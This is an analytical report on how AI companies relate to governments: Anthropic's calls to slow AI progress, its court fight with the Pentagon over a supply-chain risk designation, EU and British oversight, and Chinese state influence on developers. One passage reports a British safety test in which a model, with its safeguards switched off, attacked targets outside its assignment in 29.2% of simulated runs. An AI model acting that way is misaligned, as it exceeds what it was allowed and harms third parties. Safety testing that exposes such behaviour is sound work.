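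Competition for staff may have encouraged restraint too. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two researchers had left Anthropic in the weeks before Amodei first called for a slowdown. One of them, Jacob Coxon, warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks recruits to tell this to the companies they turned down. If he is right, a company that appears reckless can lose recruits to its competitors.

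Amodei claims in the same essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi partly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, that it sometimes doesn't, and that events sometimes force it to act. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

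The delay also applied to training but not to buying computing power, and Anthropic kept its contracts with SpaceX. If Anthropic came out of the delay with more chips than it had in November, it could make up some of the lost time.

### Asking for a limit on everyone

Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and their bosses soon adopted the phrase. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his three-step plan, independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

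Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

A simple example shows why a company might want a limit that applies to every company, even if it would refuse to adopt that limit alone. Each cell gives the outcome's value to company A, then to company B, counting both profit and safety.

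| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each. A law that made both slow down would give them 3 each. Each company can therefore sincerely want the law and still race until it takes effect.

Now suppose that racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2. A company would then prefer to slow down if it knew its rival would, but it would still get 0 if it slowed down and its rival raced. If *q* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so the company should slow down when *q* is more than 50%. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a study from KU Leuven and the non-profit Future of Life Institute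 that calls this kind of situation "Trust".

Inspections let each company see what its rivals are doing, which can solve the second problem but not the first, in which a company would race even if it were certain that its rival had slowed down. Amodei's proposals would deal with both. Evaluators would provide the inspections, and he argues that regulation is needed because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). Competitors who privately agree to limit development may also break competition law, so they would need the government's help even if they trusted one another.

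Amodei's November essay gives an unusually clear example of the gap between what a company will do alone and what it wants everyone to do. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop its successors, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Fear of losing ground would explain the difference well, but Anthropic may also have started with a short period because it is still experimenting with the idea.

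Critics see a commercial motive in these appeals. Karpf points out that Anthropic asked for a slower race while it was winning and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative argues that costly rules would protect established companies from newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, warned that the leading companies would write the rules.

This kind of self-interest is compatible with the survival argument, since a leading company that wants to freeze the race may be afraid of losing it. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why companies that are behind would agree. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up, yet Musk and Hassabis supported the plan.

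However, neither the support nor the evaluators cost much. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation work. The annual $200 million equals about two days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at the full rate. Losing secrecy may be a greater concern. According to thezvi, the laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

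Zuckerberg disagreed with the call for a general slowdown. In an essay in August he had argued that competing interests keep one another in check, and that the best course was to deliver superintelligence to everyone. Platformer criticised him for treating monopoly as the main danger and neglecting the risk of people losing control of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he also wanted America to build energy supplies and infrastructure faster, and that he defended distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. These views would suit a company trying to catch up, because a general slowdown could leave it behind and distillation could help it copy the leaders. He may also simply believe that competition makes AI safer.

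Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei's second essay within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A government would have to enforce such limits, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September for fear of losing ground to China, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports.

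## How do Western governments and AI companies work together?

The US government buys AI from frontier developers, helps them build data centres and tests some of their models, mostly by agreement. The European Union can fine the same companies but has very few frontier developers of its own. In a 2026 dispute, the Pentagon and Anthropic each refused the other's terms.

### Buying AI for the Pentagon

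In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered integrating AI across the department, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials had already spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it to support top-secret projects.

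These companies have more bargaining power than traditional defence suppliers because they have many other customers. Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets, earned nearly three quarters of its 2024 revenue from the US government. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annualised revenue, which had reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026.

Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that civilian industry also pays for most AI development. The Pentagon therefore has to attract companies that could manage without it. Bowne surveyed and interviewed managers at AI companies and found that most saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred contracts that they could negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the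 work went on. He recommended wider use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules.

Bowne finished his research before the 2025 agreements, and his sample included AI companies of all sizes. A small company seeking its first large contract has much less bargaining power than Anthropic or Google.

### Land, permits and Stargate

The federal government also helps companies build data centres. In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141 opened federal land to frontier data centres, but companies had to pay for construction themselves and supply clean electricity. President Trump rescinded other AI directives within days of taking office but kept this one until 23 July, when he replaced it with Executive Order 14318. Stanford HAI lists the replacement among three AI orders he issued that day alongside a national AI plan.

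Under the new order, a data centre project qualifies for help if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power or its sponsor commits at least $500 million. A new site the size of Colossus 1, at 300 megawatts, would easily qualify. The order dropped the clean-power condition. Agencies are to speed up environmental reviews, make federal land available and look for ways to support these projects financially, such as loans and tax incentives.

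An executive order can't create a budget, though, and companies still pay for most of the building. Political support for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, could easily be mistaken for public money. Trump announced the programme at the White House on 21 January 2025, and its backers said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. The US government was not among the first shareholders, which were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the only state-backed investor of the four.

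American taxpayers contribute indirectly through state tax incentives. xAI opened Colossus 1 before either executive order existed, which suggests that federal help has more effect on where and how quickly companies build than on whether they build.

Stargate has since become a way for other governments to get computing power. OpenAI has partnerships under that name in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway. Stanford HAI observes that private companies are increasingly central to what governments call national AI infrastructure.

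### Overseeing companies without a federal law

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so federal oversight depends heavily on companies' cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Its testers can warn a company about a dangerous model, but the agreements don't let them forbid the model's release.

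The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised safety controls, outside audits and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A few days later he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported.

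The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger powers. It can demand documents and take companies to court for deceiving consumers or competing unfairly. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC could use its powers to expose a company that misleads people about its safety practices, but it has no general authority to approve models.

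Some of the binding rules come from individual US states. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill in July 2025, but Trump tried to limit such laws with an executive order that December.

Companies also have a growing voice in federal policy. Stanford HAI counted 102 AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings in 2025, compared with five in 2017. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group. These figures don't measure whose advice Congress follows.

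### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over two contract restrictions. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without human control.

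Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

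The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not have a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. A commander would have good reason to dislike asking a software company for permission during a battle. But the calls would have concerned only the two prohibited uses, and the court in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a wider role in operations.

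On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would be calling Anthropic too dangerous to use while treating its product as essential.

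Amodei refused on 26 February, after offering several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

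In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Yet on 4 March, the day the company received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The negotiations failed, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the wider ban in late March, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, these early rulings meant that Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

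Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. In April Anthropic offered several agencies access to it for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Both rulings can be in force at once because they concern different laws.

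| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| What the court counted as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Conduct that could limit what a system does, even without hostile intent |
| Anthropic's ability to interfere | No access to a model after delivery | Control over training and, in theory, over later versions |
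| Procedural failings | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Punishment for criticism | Yes | No |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |

The court in Washington decided that a company's motive didn't matter in judging whether it was a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Claude's training makes it refuse some tasks, so the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse an important one.

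Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She thought the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or choose another product, but a hidden fault may appear only in an emergency.

The factual question was what Anthropic could do to a model the Pentagon already had. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Lin had found that Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and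 its cloud providers test before using.

Those tests make sabotage less likely to succeed, but they might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. The Pentagon therefore had some reason for caution, but this better justifies choosing another supplier than excluding Anthropic from other companies' defence work. Still, a contractor could build Claude into a product that the Pentagon later came to depend on.

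The courts also differed in how far they trusted the government's judgement. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin accepted that security officials deserve deference but thought the evidence contradicted their explanation. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential days before declaring it a risk.

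On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could apply to any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

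The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as binding until a court or the Pentagon changes it. They may have to remove Claude from their defence work and certify that they don't use it there.

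### Who can refuse whom?

Lin's ruling left Anthropic free to refuse the Pentagon's terms and the Pentagon free to refuse to buy from Anthropic. The case was about whether the government could also cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

Those customers are worth far more to Anthropic than the original contract. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100% and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A loss of $3 billion would be 30 times the maximum annual revenue from its Pentagon agreement. The government therefore had much more power over Anthropic through other companies that wanted to keep selling to the military than it had as a buyer.

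Competition between developers also helped the government. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If four suitable suppliers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular demand, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The pressure to survive can also make companies easier for a government to influence, because a company that fears losing ground to its rivals has more reason to agree.

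However, what happens to one supplier can influence what the others decide. Seeing Anthropic punished might frighten the others into agreeing or persuade them to resist together. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and technology trade associations also backed the company. OpenAI and Google nevertheless remained free to sell to the Pentagon.

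Anthropic now argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The National Law Review agrees that the government might use the same law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A small company that depends on defence contractors would find that threat harder to withstand than Anthropic did.

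The government could influence where Anthropic sold its models, but it had much less power over frontier development and did not decide what Anthropic built next. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, continued training models and listed its shares in November. The Pentagon found another supplier but did not get Claude on its own terms.

### European law and British testing

The EU's power comes from its market. Its AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. Since August 2025, the Act has required these companies to disclose information about their models and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks.

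The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to change, restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $30 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $900 million. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

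The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of its peak speed, Colossus 1 could perform that many in about a day and a half:

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10²⁰ × 0.4) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours

A frontier developer can't realistically stay below this threshold, but it can choose how to show that it complies. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies follow the law. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law still applies to both.

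A company can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text, blaming uncertainty about European regulation. A company that does this loses customers but can continue to develop the model elsewhere. The Commission therefore has a strong influence over what Europeans can use, but less over what American laboratories train.

Europe can make AI companies obey its rules because its market is valuable, but it has few frontier developers of its own. Frontier development requires billions of dollars and a great many chips. The American hyperscalers could pay for their chips with money from older cloud and advertising businesses, and Europe has few companies of that kind. Europe's best-known frontier developer, France's Mistral, operates on a much smaller scale than the American leaders.

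European governments can't make up the difference as customers. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in European public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom. Anthropic spent more than twice the European total on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Britain has a frontier laboratory in London, Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. The British government's main tool is the AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers to test models. No British law requires developers to give the institute a model before release, so early access depends on their agreement.

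That agreement can give the institute unusually deep access. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. Outsiders who could use only the protected public version would have had difficulty discovering this. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra more than three weeks before the institute reported the result, and the institute had no power to delay the release.

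### What governments can demand

Western governments have considerable power over AI companies once a model is on the market. The European Commission can order changes to the model, California can require the company to report safety incidents, and the Pentagon can exclude the model from defence work. Governments can also delay data centre construction by holding up permits and electricity connections. Companies that don't comply risk fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

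Before a model is released, Britain and the US federal government rely much more on requests. Companies let the two governments' institutes test unreleased models partly because the testers may find faults and partly because cooperating may help the companies avoid stricter laws. A company could stop cooperating if testing began to take too much time, especially if its competitors were about to release something better.

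No Western government has required companies to get a licence before a frontier training run, or limited how quickly they may improve their models. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be a step towards such limits, but Congress has not adopted it. Washington also has not used the Defense Production Act to make a developer supply a model without its usual restrictions, although Hegseth threatened to. Even if he had succeeded, the Pentagon would have gained access only to the existing version of Claude, and would still have needed Anthropic's researchers to build the next one.

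## How do the Chinese state and AI companies work together, and how does that differ from the West?

China's best-known AI models come from private companies, which raise most of their money from founders, investors and older businesses. The government owns little of these companies, but it decides whether they may offer a chatbot to the public, limits which foreign chips they can buy, and in 2026 began requiring some of their leading researchers to get permission before travelling abroad.

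### Who builds frontier models in China?

Five developers matter most.

| Developer | Models | Main owners | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang's own fortune and, since 2026, outside investors |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Shareholders (listed in New York and Hong Kong) | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Global investors, the founder and employees | Advertising, mostly on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok |
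| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Founders and investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | Investors and paying users |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Shareholders (listed in Hong Kong), including local government funds | Investors and customers, many of them state-owned |

Alibaba and ByteDance, like Google and Meta, pay for their AI with money from older businesses. The start-ups need investors, some of whom are also their competitors. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, has invested in Zhipu, and that subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba were major backers of MiniMax, a smaller developer.

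Moonshot's money comes mostly from private investors. *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* reports that the venture arm of Meituan, a food delivery company, led the $2 billion round, and that the state-owned telecom company China Mobile also invested. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models. Investors then valued the company at $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The figure in that headline is in Singapore dollars.

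Zhipu has the closest ties to the state. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019. State-backed investors from a Beijing technology district joined a 3 billion yuan funding round in December 2024, and a Hangzhou city fund joined another of more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, which cites Reuters. NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO* reports that such support helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned companies.

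### Private spending and state money

The largest Chinese companies' budgets are bigger than the best-known state fund. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan in total, less than half of what Alibaba plans to invest in an average year.

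By American standards these are modest sums. Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was larger than Alibaba's three-year plan.

State spending looks much larger if it includes data centres. Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that China's AI capital spending would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, with as much as 400 billion from government and about $24 billion, or some 170 billion yuan, from the big internet companies. The figure for the internet companies was probably too low. The Financial Times put ByteDance's 2025 spending at about 150 billion yuan, and Alibaba's plan averaged another 127 billion a year. Public and private spending may therefore have been closer than Bank of America forecast, but the state's share was still far larger than in the United States. Little of that public money went directly to the developers in the table.

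The Chinese state makes much of its investment in companies through government guidance funds. A ministry, province or city puts in part of the capital, invites banks and companies to add more, and appoints managers to choose the investments. In March 2025 the central government announced a guidance fund for young technology companies and hoped the fund would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. The fund covers many technologies, and most of the money would have to come from other investors.

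Local government funds often want their investments to benefit their own area. When Zhipu took money from Hangzhou, it promised to focus on serving businesses in the surrounding province and the Yangtze River Delta. Hangzhou and Beijing were both trying to become AI centres, so Zhipu could raise money from two local governments with different interests. Public investors like these influence where a company looks for customers without necessarily directing its research.

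### National plans and state customers

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Such plans set priorities for ministries, provinces and state-owned companies, which then write their own targets and budgets. An official who wants promotion has a reason to show progress on the plan, even if it doesn't order any particular company to do anything.

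The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council published in August 2025, is mostly about using AI. It calls for adoption of AI-enabled devices and software agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in areas from factories to public services. Developers can benefit without changing their research, because the policy gives hospitals, banks and city offices a reason to buy products the developers already sell.

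Zhipu's accounts show how much public-sector customers can matter to a Chinese AI company. These customers generally want models installed on their own computers for privacy. In the first nine months of 2025, telecom companies, most of which are state-owned in China, provided 13.6% of Zhipu's revenue from such installations, and other public-sector customers provided 29.4%. ChinaTalk thinks Zhipu's second-largest customer was almost certainly a regional branch of China Telecom. These figures exclude models Zhipu sells over the internet, so the public sector's share of total revenue could be well below 43%.

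MiniMax earns most of its money from consumers, mainly through an app for talking to AI companions, and has received less government money than Zhipu. Yet the two companies listed in Hong Kong within two days of each other in January 2026, and MiniMax raised slightly more. This suggests that the state does not decide which AI companies can succeed.

### Cheap computing and empty data centres

Local governments also help small companies rent computing power by issuing vouchers that cover part of the bill at approved data centres. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 cities had promised vouchers, typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000. Vouchers can keep a small company going, but they can't pay for frontier training. At Colossus 1's price per chip, $280,000 would buy eight chips.

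Local governments and the three large state-owned telecom companies also own data centres, and they helped drive a building boom in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported, citing Chinese media, that as much as 80% of the newly built capacity was unused. Many of the developers had little experience of AI. They had built training sites in remote places with cheap electricity, but demand then moved towards inference, which works better close to users. In July, Reuters reported that data centres were using only about 20–30% of their capacity and that the central government was planning a national network to sell the surplus.

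Chinese AI companies have complained of too little compute during the same period. A glut and a shortage can coexist because a half-empty data centre with unsuitable chips in a remote province is little help to a company trying to train a model on thousands of connected chips. The glut also weakens the idea that the state directs AI investment efficiently from the centre, since local officials followed a national priority but nobody matched the data centres to customers.

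The central government's preference for Chinese chips can make shortages worse. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The order didn't cover entirely privately funded sites. But according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, President Trump later said the Chinese government had broadly refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". Trump wanted to sell those chips, so his account may leave out other reasons for the refusal.

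The limits on chip purchases make sense as industrial policy because they guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. But they hurt AI developers, since a company trying only to build the best model would want the freedom to buy the best chips. This is one of the clearest cases in which the state's goals conflict with the companies'.

### Permits, special shares and travel limits

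Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which includes most chatbots, before offering it to the Chinese public. To register, a company assesses the model's safety and files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. Political content is among the main concerns.

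In practice, this gives the regulator a veto over public release. The rules don't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a developer doesn't need such permission to start a training run.

State bodies can also gain influence through very small shareholdings, often called "golden shares". In 2021 a company owned by state entities bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and received the right to appoint one of its three directors. An ordinary investor with a 1% stake would not normally get a board seat. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that a fund linked to the internet regulator had bought a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both subsidiaries published or distributed content, so the shares are good evidence of political control over media, but much weaker evidence about who decides how to train the companies' AI models, Doubao and Qwen.

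The travel limits affect model developers more directly. State-owned companies have long held the passports of senior executives, but restrictions on staff at private companies were unusual. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, citing Bloomberg, reported that some founders, researchers and executives now needed approval for any trip abroad, whereas some private-sector engineers had previously only had to report their plans. Officials chose people for their importance to the country rather than their rank. In September 2026 the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives, according to InternetUA, which also cited Bloomberg.

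These limits are meant to stop knowledge from leaving China, but they can't make anyone do good research. They could also backfire, since ambitious engineers may leave the country early in their careers to avoid being restricted later.

The same concern led the government to intervene when Meta bought Manus, a maker of AI agents, for $2 billion. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities demanded that Meta undo the purchase, and the Financial Times reported that they had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation.

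Officials have considered keeping models at home as well. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, citing Reuters, reported in July 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access, possibly including open models. The officials also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups. It was unclear whether any of these measures would take effect. On 27 July, about three weeks after the report, Moonshot released K3, the most prominent Chinese model of the summer, for anyone to download, so any limit set by then did not prevent its release.

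### How much of the world's compute does China have?

China hosted about 15% of the computing power in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues in March 2025, compared with about 75% for the United States. Chinese customers had just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's chip sales data. That is roughly one million H100 equivalents, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers owned. Several differences between the two estimates can together explain most of the gap.

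The 15% figure depends partly on the numerical precision at which computing speed is measured, which here is 16-bit. Counting each system at its fastest precision instead lowers China's share of the combined Chinese and American total from 17% to 11%.

The dates matter too. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while tighter American rules on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China, interrupted Nvidia's official sales there. Suppose China began the year with 10% and its own stock grew by half. Its share would then have fallen to:

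10% × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 5%

So China's share can halve while its computing power grows. Epoch AI does find that the share has declined over time.

Pilz and colleagues' dataset is so incomplete that missing machines may explain some of the rest. Missing American machines make China's share look too large, while missing Chinese machines make it look too small. The paper also counts machines located in China, while Epoch counts chips bought by companies based there.

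Epoch's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, and reports suggest that smuggling continued in 2025. The world total already includes these chips because Nvidia sold them, so a correction would only move them from another owner to China. Moving 300,000 H100e would raise China's share to about 6.5%. Reaching 15% would take around two million, and Epoch doubts that smuggling has come close to that scale.

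The computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is a larger uncertainty. MiniMax told investors that it had no training clusters of its own, and several of its cloud suppliers were based in Singapore. DayOne's data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia had 584,000 H100e in November 2026. If Chinese companies rented all of it, that site alone would give them more than half as much computing power as Chinese customers owned in total at the end of 2025. The 5% is therefore a reasonable estimate of ownership, but Chinese developers can probably use more.

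Estimates of where China gets its chips also seem to conflict. Epoch finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of computing power in China. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that all Chinese chipmakers together had 41% of the home market. Both could be right if IDC counts chips rather than computing power, because Huawei's best chips are rated several times faster than Nvidia's H20. But rated speed may overstate Huawei's share of computing power, since its chips don't necessarily run as well in practice.

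None of these estimates separates state owners from private ones. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or shared clusters in China, but this isn't enough to work out the state's share of computing power, because the count gives little information about the clusters' size or use.

### Is DeepSeek carrying out a state plan?

Simple accounts of Chinese AI commonly describe the companies either as carrying out a government plan or as ordinary competitors that happen to be in China. DeepSeek is a useful test of both because it began without outside investors and has since become important to China's policy of technological self-sufficiency.

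DeepSeek's funding suggests that it is not carrying out a state plan, under which one would expect officials to supply much of its money and choose its projects. Liang Wenfeng started the company in 2023 with money from his hedge fund. He still held nearly 90% of it before its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026 and raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that he put in about $3 billion himself.

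The national AI fund invested only about $150 million, which was 2% of the round and about 0.3% of a company worth $50 billion. The fund had earlier planned to invest much more and at one point expected to lead the round. If Liang resisted a bigger state role, that would be strong evidence of his independence, but the fund may have had its own reasons to invest less.

The state fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors. Most of them had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang, the founder, give up their votes and wait five years before selling. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that only the state fund bought its shares directly, could vote and could sell at any time. Tencent was reportedly considering investing about ten times as much as the fund, without a vote. A profit-seeking founder would not normally give the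 best terms to such a small investor, so Liang either wanted the government's goodwill or felt unable to refuse.

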